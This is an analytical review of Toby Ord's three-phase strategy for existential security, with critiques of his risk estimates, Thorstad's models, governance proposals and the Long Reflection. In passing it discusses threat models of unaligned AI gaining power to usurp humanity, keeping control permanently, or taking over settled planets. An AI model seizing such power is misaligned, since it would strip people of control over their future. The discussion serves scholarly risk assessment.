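# Existential security and Toby Ord's three-phase strategy for humanity

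## Ord's three-phase plan and the case for it

Existential security is a condition in which the risk of humanity permanently ruining its future is low and stays low. It is the first goal in a three-phase plan for humanity that the philosopher Toby Ord set out in 2020. Before turning to the long-term future, Ord worked at Oxford on the ethics of global health and poverty and helped start effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. He is now a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

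In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and existential risks as risks that threaten to cause it. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, also titled *The Precipice* (2020), he defined this potential more exactly as the value of the best futures that humanity could realistically reach. An existential catastrophe reduces the many paths that human history might still take to a few poor ones. Extinction leaves a single path, with no people on it. After an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, the survivors can never rebuild. In an unrecoverable dystopia, such as a worldwide totalitarian regime able to keep itself in power indefinitely, civilisation remains but has no way out.

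Ord's definition requires the loss to be permanent. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people but does not qualify, because Europe recovered. He defines humanity broadly to include our "rightful heirs", which could mean much-altered descendants or even digital beings, provided they could fulfil the potential we have now.

In a 2019 talk that previewed the book, Ord laid out the three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security by defusing the threats it already faces and building norms and institutions that keep later risks low. It then takes as long as it needs for the Long Reflection, working out which possible futures would be best, which are feasible, and how to get there without a fatal mistake. It sets out to achieve its potential only after that. People can start reflecting now, but Ord thinks that reflection, unlike safety, can wait.

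William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, had already used both phrases in 2018. In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he described a first stage that would cut extinction risk to almost zero and put humanity in a position of "existential security", followed by a "long reflection" of perhaps a million years. He thought it very unlikely that events would go this way. He had also discussed the reflection in an earlier interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018). According to the organisation's summary, the suggested length there was only hundreds or thousands of years. Ord gave the first detailed account of existential security, and widened the target from extinction to all three kinds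 of catastrophe.

Ord uses the term for a state of the world, but it also has a second meaning, from international relations, as an approach to policy. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposes a framework for security policy centred on protecting humankind's survival. Sears warns that thinking in terms of national security could make some threats to humanity worse. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, treats Sears's framework as the first attempt within the study of existential risk to define security explicitly and turn it into a guide for policy. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, still works within that framework.

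### The argument for this order

The case for taking the phases in Ord's order comes down to five premises:

1. Human-made existential risk is now high, because humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom.
2. Humanity cannot survive risk at this level for many centuries.
3. The future at stake is vast.
4. Nobody yet knows which future is best.
5. Waiting to find out costs little.

The case for existential security rests on three premises. The first is that existential risk is high, which makes safety urgent. The second is that this level of risk is unsustainable. At one chance in six per century, humanity would last about six more centuries on average, so it has to reduce the risk permanently, not just survive one century. The third is the size of the future, which explains why safety should come ahead of so many other good causes. The case for a period of reflection afterwards needs two more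 premises. One is that we don't know what the best future is, since a civilisation that knew could pursue it as soon as it was safe. The other is that little would be lost by delay, which MacAskill argues by comparing a million-year pause with the trillions of years for which stars will burn.

Someone can reject one of the premises and still accept another. A person who thinks existential risk is already small, and will stay small, has no reason to drop the Long Reflection. If anything, humanity could begin it sooner.

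### How high the risk is

Humanity has a track record of surviving natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries, and if the natural risk of extinction had been 1 percent per century, the odds of surviving this long would be about two in a billion. Ord uses the fossil record to estimate that the total natural risk is no more than about 1 in 10,000 per century. There is no comparable record for the risks that people create, so he has to rely on judgment. His best guess in 2020 was a risk of about 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and 1 in 6 for this one.

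His leading example of power without wisdom is an episode from the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine, out of radio contact and under what looked like attack, ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough to launch on the other three submarines sent to Cuba. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard this one, and he refused. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would have ended in nuclear war with the Soviets between 10 and 50 percent, but he calls the habit of equating such a war with the end of humanity a needless exaggeration.

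Within his one-in-six estimate of existential risk over the coming hundred years, Ord gave nuclear war 1 in 1,000, climate change 1 in 1,000, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and unaligned AI (systems whose goals are not the ones people intended) 1 in 10. Engineered pandemics and AI make up roughly four-fifths of the total, so the estimate depends mostly on two technologies whose worst outcomes nobody has observed. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books reconstructed the AI figure as an even chance that AI surpasses human intelligence this century, multiplied by a one-in-five chance that this ends in catastrophe. Ord told an audience in 2019 that he did not expect every reader to reach his numbers from the evidence in the book.

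Ord reassessed the four risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, a lecture he gave in February 2024. He judged that climate risk had fallen, partly because human efforts had helped put emissions on course for the lower-middle part of the range scientists had considered, well below the worst pathway. Climate scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This did not reduce the danger itself, but it showed that the extreme cases had always been less likely than previously thought. Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to lapse in two years, and a foundation that supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. In 2020 Ord had taken some comfort from the lack of any known way for existing arsenals to cause extinction,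 but he now expected those arsenals to grow.

Ord found it harder to say whether the risk from pandemics had risen or fallen. Covid exposed weak institutions, governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI was starting to make dangerous biological knowledge easier to get. But several vaccines arrived within a year, when the previous record was ten years. Ord found the shift in AI from game-playing agents to language models somewhat reassuring, because language models learn a great deal about human values from what people have written and are not inherently agents. He added that people could probably build agents out of them, and developers have since done so. He also saw the race between the largest companies on Earth as a bad development and governments' sudden interest in AI as a good one.

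Ord gave no new probabilities. He had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much, so a risk could have doubled without changing its listed probability. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to take over the world, was 2038.

Others in the field give estimates higher than one in six. In February 2026, before a summit on existential security, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. This is weak support for Ord, because an event about existential risk draws people who already think the risk deserves their attention. The question also differed slightly from his,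 and some respondents thought that permanent disempowerment need not be a catastrophe if human values survived. Still, one in six is not an outlier among Ord's colleagues, since it falls near the bottom of the middle half of their answers.

The strongest argument that Ord's figures are far too high comes from a critic who splits each of the two large risks into steps that must all happen. For a pandemic to cause extinction, a suitable pathogen must be possible (the critic says 1 percent), engineers must be able to make it this century (10 percent), someone must produce and release it (20 percent), and public policy and medicine must both fail (10 percent each). Multiplying these gives 2 in a million, less than a ten-thousandth of Ord's figure. The guesses are low partly because a disease would have to lead to the deaths of over 99.9999 percent of people to leave fewer than about 7,000 survivors,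 and Ebola, about the deadliest infection that spreads between humans, kills around 90 percent of those who catch it. Deadliness also trades off against other traits. When researchers made H5N1 flu spread through the air between ferrets, none of the ferrets that caught it that way died.

The critic allows a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century, then a 10% chance for each of three further steps: that such a system gains the power to usurp humanity, that it has a reason to, and that it wipes humanity out or keeps control for good. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 2,000, compared with Ord's 1 in 10. The critic argues that taking power requires loyalty and coordination as well as intelligence, and that an AI need not be the single-minded maximiser Ord describes.

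If these numbers are right, humanity faces some risks worth reducing but is not at a precipice in Ord's sense. However, errors compound when many guesses are multiplied together. Tripling each of the five pandemic guesses raises the answer 243-fold, to about 1 in 2,000. The steps are probably not independent either, since a group skilled enough to build such a pathogen might well be able to make it evade vaccines. The calculation also covers only extinction, whereas Ord's figure includes unrecoverable collapse.

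The critic's even odds of human-level AI this century now look much too low, since the median respondent in the 2026 survey expected an even chance of it by 2033. Yet raising that step to certainty only doubles the critic's estimate of AI risk, to 1 in 1,000. The main disagreement is over the other three steps, which concern alignment and control. The critic fairly complains that Ord never shows how he got from the evidence to his numbers, so nobody can say at which step he went wrong. It seems safe to accept that human-made risk now exceeds natural risk, since even the critic's figure for AI alone is five times Ord's ceiling for all natural risk. Whether human-made risk is anywhere near one in six depends largely on AI, and careful people's estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of hundreds.

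### Why the far future should count

The astronomical claim that the future is vast is hard to dispute. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and humanity has existed for a fifth of that. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, and some of the Milky Way's stars will burn for trillions. The debate is about whether this gives people alive today a reason to act.

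The reviewer in The New York Review of Books found Ord's case "incomplete", asking why anyone should make sacrifices for people who would otherwise never exist, and where those sacrifices should stop. If each century of civilisation has the same value, V, and the risk stays at one in six per century, the expected value of the future is about 6V. Permanently halving the risk raises that to 12V, and removing all human-made risk raises it to 10,000V. Each step towards safety makes the next one more valuable, so the duty to make sacrifices for safety keeps growing until the living become "moral slaves" to the future.

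The reviewer prefers to start from a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. If we learned that humanity would die out soon after us, much of what we do, such as cancer research or scholarship, would lose its point. Our own lives therefore give us a reason to care about humanity's survival. That reason weakens the further away extinction is, and few people find their work pointless because the universe will end in billions of years.

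Ord bases his case on five grounds, not on the far future alone. A catastrophe would very likely be terrible for everyone alive at the time. It would also cut off everything still to come. It would fail the 10,000 generations before us, whom we can repay only by passing on what they built. Running such a risk also shows a lack of prudence and patience. If humanity's lifespan were scaled to a single human life, humanity would be an adolescent who thinks about eight hours ahead. Finally, Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that any one of these is reason enough to care. He is wary of the purely numerical argument, which multiplies a tiny chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people, and said it had always felt to him "a bit like a trick".

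This explains fairly well why we should protect humanity. The harm to people now alive doesn't involve merely possible people, and Scheffler's point could be added to Ord's five grounds as a sixth. Ord is less convincing on how much we should sacrifice. He says that people need not drop everything else they hold dear, he gives from his own income to global health, and the spending he proposes on protecting humanity is about what the world spends on ice cream. But the objection was about what his principles imply, and moderation in practice doesn't answer it. If the far future counts in full, he needs a reason why the duty has a limit, and none of the five grounds provides one.

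Appealing to several grounds also causes a problem later in the plan. All five grounds support existential security, but the case for the Long Reflection depends on the ones about the far future and humanity's place in the cosmos. Someone moved only by the deaths of people now alive has a reason to get through this century, and someone moved by a debt to earlier generations has a reason to hand the world on intact, but neither has much reason to spend a very long time deciding what to do with the galaxy.

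## Existential security: what it requires and whether it can be reached

Existential security requires the total risk over humanity's whole future to be small, so a single safe century is not enough. The total need not be zero, which Ord thinks is impossible to achieve and could backfire if pursued. The level of risk can occasionally rise, as long as it falls over the long run.

Ord divides the work into two strands that people can pursue at the same time. The first is preserving humanity's potential by getting through the dangers of the next few decades. The second is protecting that potential by building lasting safeguards, until failure becomes almost impossible. He compares preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat.

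He also pictures the total risk as a budget that humanity can never replenish. Each century uses some of it, leaving less for later generations. The comparison works because small risks roughly add together, so ten centuries at 1 percent use about as much of the budget as one century at 10 percent.

### The arithmetic of lasting safety

If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at one in six per century, humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 percent. Cutting the risk to 1 percent per century would greatly improve those odds but would not achieve existential security, because catastrophe would still come after 100 centuries on average, only 5 percent of the time *Homo sapiens* has already existed.

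A risk that keeps falling has a very different result. Ord's example starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent, and so on. The chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is then

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.9046

or about 90.46 percent, however many centuries go by. This works because the separate risks add up to a finite amount: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … comes to 10 percentage points. The entire future uses up about as much of the budget as ten centuries at a steady 1 percent.

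The same decline starting from 1 in 6 gives only about a 17 percent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe indefinitely. If the risk halved every century instead, the chance would be about 70 percent. No later improvement could raise it above 83 percent, because the first century carries a one-in-six risk. Ord therefore needs both strands, preserving to keep humanity from using up most of its risk budget early, and protecting so that catastrophe isn't merely delayed.

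A constant risk can also be low enough if it is tiny and the future is finite. If the last stars die in a trillion years, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1 percent over that time. Ord's ceiling for natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, is about a hundred million times higher. At that ceiling, humanity would last about a million years on average even if people added no risk of their own, so a civilisation that wanted to outlive the Sun would eventually have to deal with natural risks too.

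### Why Ord thinks the risk could keep falling

If every century brought a completely new set of dangers, people would have to work harder and harder to keep the risk going down. Ord gives two reasons to expect the task to be easier than that. Some safeguards work across many centuries, such as a better understanding of existential risk, institutions for managing it, and a culture of prudence and patience. The number of new technological dangers may also be limited, because technology may eventually reach a ceiling. Neither reason shows that the task will be easier, since institutions decay unless people maintain them, and nobody knows how many dangerous inventions would come before the ceiling.

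Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that institutions can't be improved by the usual trial and error when the risks are existential, because there would be no chance to learn from a catastrophe afterwards. Governments have to act on reasoned guesses about events that have never happened, and find the political will to do so without a disaster in living memory. He thinks this will take new institutions, but says it isn't yet clear which would help most. He suggested reserving seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords for ombudspersons who represent future generations. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020), a hostile review of the book, lists other ideas, including more money and power for the World Health Organization and new international governing bodies. The reviewer objects that scientists and entrepreneurs aren't following a philosopher's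 plan and will keep building the future regardless. This is a real difficulty for Ord, because safeguards have to keep up with new technologies, and the people developing them haven't agreed to wait.

Ord thinks international coordination matters partly because war makes other risks worse. He told Fitch that perhaps a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if people could rule out war between great powers. Even that diplomatic achievement would only lower his estimate of the total risk from one in six, or about 17 percent, to 15 percent.

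Settling other planets, which many people have hoped would solve the problem, would remove only some risks. These are mainly natural ones, which are already a tiny part of Ord's estimate of the total risk. In chapter 7 of *The Precipice*, Ord accepts that settlement would help if each planet's risk were independent. If two planets each faced an independent one-in-six risk, the chance of losing both would be 1 in 36, and more settlements would reduce it further. But many risks are not independent. Disease, war and tyranny can spread between planets, and an unaligned AI that took over one would probably take over the rest.

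### Thorstad's challenge

It is natural to think that the higher the risk, the more valuable it is to reduce it. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), argues that this is often the wrong way round. His simplest model, which he adapts from Ord, makes the same assumptions as the New York Review of Books reviewer's sums: a constant value, *v*, for each century and a constant risk, *r*. He treats every catastrophe as extinction. The expected value of the future is then

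*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With *r* at 1/6 this is 5*v*. (The New York Review of Books reviewer's figure of about six centuries also counts the current one in full.)

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on the risk level. At a risk of one in six, halving this century's risk adds 1/12 to the chance of survival, survival is worth 6*v*, and the gain is half a century's value. Even removing this century's risk entirely would gain only one century's value. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but survival is worth less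 because whoever survives faces the same higher risk in the next century. A cut of fixed size, by contrast, is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point gains *v* when the risk is 1 percent, but only 0.06*v* when it is one in six.

This casts doubt on the claim that reducing risk has astronomical value, far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease. Reducing risk still has value, because a century of human life is worth a great deal.

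The model is crude, and Thorstad tries several changes that make it more favorable to Ord's view. One is to make safeguards permanent. Halving the risk in every century gains 6*v*, twelve times as much as halving it in this century alone, which is a good argument for protecting as well as preserving. But even a 90 percent cut in every century gains only 54*v*. Thorstad also lets the value of a century grow. With a risk of one in six per century, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 0.6*v* if value grows in proportion to time, 6.6*v* if it grows with the square of time, and about 109*v* if it grows with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in all directions. Indefinite exponential growth could make the value infinite, but Thorstad finds this implausible. At 2.1 percent growth a year, income per person would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

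The best escape is what Thorstad, borrowing a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the time of perils hypothesis: risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives this period. Let *N* be the number of dangerous centuries. The gain from cutting this century's risk by *f* becomes

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *S*

where *S* is the value of the safe future that follows. The first part can never exceed *v*, so any astronomical value has to come from the second. The table applies this formula to a risk of one in six and a 10 percent cut.

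| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 13.9*v* | 8.1*v* | 3.3*v* | 0.6*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 139*v* | 80*v* | 32*v* | 5.3*v* | 0.1*v* |

The danger has to end soon and the later risk has to be very low. If either condition fails, most of the value disappears.

Thorstad's model holds the later risk constant, however, whereas Ord's security requires it to keep falling. Suppose the risk is one in six in each of two centuries and then follows Ord's declining series, and humanity has the billion years, or 10 million centuries, for which the Earth should stay habitable. The safe future is then worth about 9 million *v*, and the same 10 percent cut gains more than 100,000*v*. Even if this scenario has only a 1 percent chance, the expected gain is over 1,000*v*. So to refute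 the astronomical claim, Thorstad would need to show that the time of perils hypothesis is extremely unlikely, not just poorly supported, or that small chances of vast gains should not decide what people do. Ord can't use this reply comfortably, because he is himself suspicious of arguments that multiply tiny chances by enormous numbers. He would do better with evidence that the danger will end.

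### Whether the time of perils will end

Ord hopes that humanity will grow up. He treats it as a collective agent that can acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individual people do not change much. Thorstad replies that Ord never explains why these virtues should grow, or how they would reduce the risk by so much. On unity, Thorstad reckons that a country with 5 percent of the world's people would have at most twenty times as many people to care about if it joined a united world, so its reasons for reducing existential risk would grow at most twentyfold. The increase would be smaller for the largest countries, which already contain more than 15 percent of the world's people.

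But this limits how much more a united humanity would care about the risk, and has little bearing on how much it could do to reduce it. A country in an arms race may care a great deal about safety and still be unable to stop. Thorstad's argument about patience is stronger. Commissioners for future generations and similar reforms have drawn attention to climate change, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

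Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model offers an economic argument that does not depend on virtue. In the model, as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose from dying. A society that allocated its resources well would therefore move workers and research into safety, and the risk could fall exponentially towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has two main doubts. First, the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most of the risk that worries Ord comes from technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could be used to aim them at it. Second, the result assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety. No country suffers all the harm from a global catastrophe, so each has reason to leave the spending to others,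 and the model does not explain how to get rival countries to act.

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, propose a way to reach existential security. They expect global institutions to emerge, which might form a world state or a looser union, that can settle disputes, build trust and end military competition between great powers. They argue that these institutions would make nuclear war less likely, remove much of the pressure to race ahead with dangerous AI or biological weapons, and stop countries from relying on each other to take costly precautions.

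Their evidence that such a system is coming is theoretical. Some realists in international relations, who think states put survival first, argue that nuclear weapons give states a strong reason to submit to a common authority, because even a small state can now destroy a large one. Alexander Wendt, a constructivist, puts more weight on the desire for recognition. He argues that people and states want others to accept them as equals, and that unequal recognition is unstable. In his view, only a world state could make equal recognition secure, and he guesses it will take about 200 years to form.

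This is the most concrete of the three accounts, because it explains how several of the largest risks could fall at the same time. But if the risk stayed at one in six per century for two more centuries before the system arrived, the chance of catastrophe in that time would be 31 percent. Jebari and Adler admit that the size of the reduction is hard to predict, and the table shows how much depends on it. They also deal only with extinction, while Ord's definition of security also covers unrecoverable dystopia. A world authority strong enough to prevent extinction might make such a dystopia more likely, which is why Ord is wary of world government. Another possibility is that advanced AI will end the danger, but Thorstad leaves this aside because he thinks it raises too many questions for a single paper.

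### Who would provide security

Humanity could survive without controlling its future. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is an earlier example. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers won the fights over land. Assadi thinks something similar could happen among digital minds. If they copied and modified themselves to compete for work, they might gradually lose any trait that did not help, perhaps including consciousness.

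Assadi names three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent this:

- **World government.** A single authority could ban practices that win competitions but make the world worse. States have grown larger over history, yet none has ever ruled everyone, and one that lasted a million years would still cover only a small part of the future. It could also arise by conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 to 15 percent of world output, and a similar jump might take one of today's powers from 15 to 95 percent.
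- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Separate actors can restrain themselves without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited their licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one place each day, with no outside enforcement. Countries managed something comparable when they restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** If defence is much easier than attack, a community can ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life partly because farmers could not yet reach them by sea.

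The probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that all three conditions fail. Someone who gave each a 50 percent chance of failing, assuming the previous ones had failed, would have to accept at least a 12.5 percent chance. To get that minimum below 1 percent, the same person would need to be nearly 80 percent confident of each condition. (Assadi would reduce these figures to allow for the chance that humanity dies out first.)

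The best defence of Ord is that avoiding ruin requires less control than choosing the future. The ozone agreement restricted one group of chemicals without limiting other economic competition, and a treaty on dangerous pathogens could be just as narrow. Assadi also leaves open the possibility that an evolutionary future might turn out well. But if competition slowly destroyed most of what humanity could have achieved, that would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, and no treaty aimed at particular weapons would prevent it.

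A different worry is that someone *will* take control in humanity's name. Hobson and Corry aim this objection mainly at Sears's security framework, though they also mention Ord. The term "humanity" is less neutral than it sounds, because powerful states have long decided who counts as fully human, and some people do far more than others to create the risks everyone faces. The language of security usually justifies emergency measures against a direct, imminent threat. Risks are more distant and uncertain and have no obvious end, so emergency powers could spread without limit. Hobson and Corry point to Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, which they say leads to planet-wide surveillance. They fear that existential security would become the work of "a global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy. *Democratising Risk*, by Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, also warns that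 studying existential risk could contribute to other sources of catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp want a more democratic approach that takes fewer risks.

Ord has a good answer to the extreme case, a permanent global tyranny. He counts it as one of three kinds of existential catastrophe, so anyone who built one would have failed to reach security by his definition. He also told Fitch that institutions determined never to fail even once might overreach without noticing. His definition helps less with ordinary domination. A powerful group could mistreat much of the world for a century without destroying humanity's long-term potential, and it would be unlikely to call its own rule a catastrophe. The safeguards therefore have to include, from the start, limits on emergency powers and a say for the people subject to those powers. Hobson and Corry do not explain how a divided world should handle a danger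 that one careless country can impose on everyone.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test so far, because governments have recognised the danger for decades and still kept the weapons. In a war game about Taiwan run by teams from an American think tank and MIT, three of the 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties. Lewis-Jones argues that concern for survival cannot explain why states accept such odds. States also want a stable sense of who they are, which scholars call ontological security, and a familiar rivalry can provide it even while putting them in physical danger. Giving up the weapons would mean giving up part of that identity. Lewis-Jones proposes "common security", in which great powers seek safety with their rivals through disarmament and mutual recognition.

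Identity probably plays a part, though South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, so a nuclear identity is not always permanent. States also have a simpler reason to keep their weapons. Each may prefer a world without them and still be afraid to disarm first, because nobody can force the others to keep their word. If distrust is the main obstacle, the political scientist Daniel Deudney's proposal looks more promising than waiting for states to change how they see themselves. He wants deep, mutual and verified arms reductions without a world state, and thinks governments are much more likely to accept these than to hand decisive military power to a central body. Verification would still be difficult. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write warhead-inspection software that looked sound but could be fooled, and the winning program accepted an object with very little fissile material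 as a real warhead. A state could use a similar trick to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

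## The long reflection and the realisation of humanity's potential

If humanity reached existential security, it would still have to decide what to do with its future. Ord sets aside his second phase for that decision, and he gave Fitch some examples of the questions it would involve. If people can leave the Earth, how should they govern a growing number of planets? If they can alter their bodies and minds, should everyone keep certain qualities in common, or should groups develop in different directions over millions of years? Would civilisations that had grown apart need a constitution to stop them from going to war?

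Ord imagines a voluntary public conversation open to everyone. Most of life would carry on around it, as it did during the Renaissance, when intellectual projects lasted for centuries. He would postpone only bold steps that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology or settling other galaxies. The reflection doesn't have to finish before humanity takes any of these steps, but people need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aims before each one.

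MacAskill's early version of the long reflection is more demanding. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects his statements from 2018. In one, perhaps ten billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is of value, and do not try to settle space in the meantime. In another, the period is a million years. Ord guesses "centuries (or more)", and longer for projects on the scale of settling other galaxies. Both philosophers are guessing how much time humanity could spare, and neither estimates how long the questions would take to answer. MacAskill compares the reflection to the time a person spends thinking before committing to a career. Ten thousand years is the same share of a billion years as seven hours is of an eighty-year life.

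The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes Ord as saying that the long reflection aims for "a final answer" to the question of which future is best. This could be the moral truth, if moral questions have true answers, or else whatever people would agree on after an ideal process of reflection. If they would never agree, Ord would look for the best compromise between the remaining views, and in a note he considers dividing the galaxies among them. MacAskill considered giving each living person an equal share of the universe and letting people trade, but he worried that many of them might miss the correct moral view, if there is one.

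The blogger's own worry is about who "we" are. The people who join a centuries-long discussion will be those who like reflecting, and they may come to think that anyone who disagrees just hasn't reflected enough. Most Europeans took no part in the Renaissance either. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Arden Koehler raised a related doubt, asking Ord whether a conversation about how the whole world should be would turn into ordinary politics. Ord agreed that current political debate falls far short. He wants conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflects who happens to be powerful. That is a good standard, but he has no procedure for meeting it. Voluntary participation also doesn't help the people who stay away, since they would have to live with the result.

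### Why reflect before acting

MacAskill starts from past moral mistakes. Aristotle defended slavery even though he was brilliant and took ethics very seriously, and people today are probably making equally bad errors without noticing. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* applies this to space settlement. If people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have spread slavery across the galaxy, and settlers today might spread factory farming.

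Moral theories that sound similar can also disagree completely about a very large future. Totalism measures a population's value by adding up everyone's welfare. Critical-level views add up how far each person's welfare is above or below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a civilisation creates a trillion minds, each with welfare 0.5. A totalist would count this as a gain of 500 billion, and a critical-level theorist as a loss of 500 billion. Someone unsure which view is right has a strong reason to find out before creating the minds.

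This is an argument from option value, since waiting keeps both choices open while acting closes one, perhaps forever. It doesn't require moral realism, the view that moral questions have objectively true answers, because people can think more or less carefully about what they want. But it does assume that reflection tends to improve people's judgment, and several of the objections below concern that assumption.

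### What it would mean to achieve our potential

Ord says little about the third phase. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (2020), he describes humanity's potential by how long humanity could last, how much of the cosmos it could reach, and how good individual lives could become. He leaves open whether achievement means just societies, well-being, knowledge or art, because on any of these measures almost all of humanity's achievement should lie in the future. In *The Long Reflection* (2020), an excerpt from the book, he includes an end to injustice towards people and towards animals in the meat industry and in the wild. He told Fitch that humans matter partly as stewards, because the brightening Sun will kill the biosphere in about a billion years unless somebody intervenes, and no other species could.

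He also told Fitch that humanity today is "pluripotent", like a cell that can still develop into many kinds of tissue. The best future might be one where we settle millions of worlds and let each go its own way, or it might be something more unified. Describing the ideal future now would mean answering a question that Ord wants to leave to the second phase.

The plan is not completely neutral, though. Ord says that without better technology humanity probably wouldn't reach even 1 percent of what it is capable of. Someone who thinks the best future is a modest one, with a stable population living well on Earth, has no reason to accept that figure. Ord can reply that he is describing what humanity could do, and that the reflection might still choose the modest future, but his case for the size of the stakes still leans towards views on which more is better.

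### The cost of waiting

The universe is expanding, and every year galaxies move permanently out of reach. Ord estimates the loss at about one part in five billion of humanity's potential per year, which he thinks is far too slow to justify a "grand strategy of haste". MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), put the number of accessible star systems at roughly 10²². On those figures, each year of delay puts about two trillion star systems out of reach. But humanity would start from the same enormous total whether it set out now or later, so the comparison depends on the share lost.

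| Length of delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Chance of a natural existential catastrophe at Ord's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 1 in 10 million | 0.05% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 1% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 63% |

Suppose 10,000 years of reflection raised humanity's chance of choosing the best future from 50 to 51 percent, and that every other future was worthless. The expected value of the future would rise by 2 percent, which is 10,000 times the loss from delay. If the reflection took a million years, the gain would still be 100 times the loss.

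The calculation assumes that value is proportional to the share of the universe that people can use, and that they would be ready to set out on the day the delay began. It treats the annual loss as constant, which makes little difference over a million years. It also leaves out people living during the reflection who would rather do something the delay rules out.

The most doubtful assumption is that humanity would be as likely to survive if it waited as if it began settling other stars immediately. An added risk of 1 in 50 million per century would reduce the expected value of the future as much as the loss of galaxies receding beyond reach. Ord's ceiling for natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, is 5,000 times higher. The true risk may be far below that ceiling, and a civilisation able to reach other stars could presumably deflect an asteroid. Waiting also adds only the risk that settlement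 would have removed. Still, a million-year reflection on one planet would require a much lower risk than humanity's record of surviving natural hazards can guarantee. This supports Ord's decision to put security first, and the centuries he suggests for reflection look much easier to defend than MacAskill's million years.

### Objections to the long reflection

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could eliminate existential risk without first making some momentous and irreversible decisions. It might need a global government or a single dominant power, and people would want to reflect on whether to have one. The economist Robin Hanson takes up the same objection. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* adds space settlement and cognitive enhancement to the decisions that might come too early. If safety conflicts with keeping options open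 throughout the process, it may make no sense to divide the strategy into two stages.

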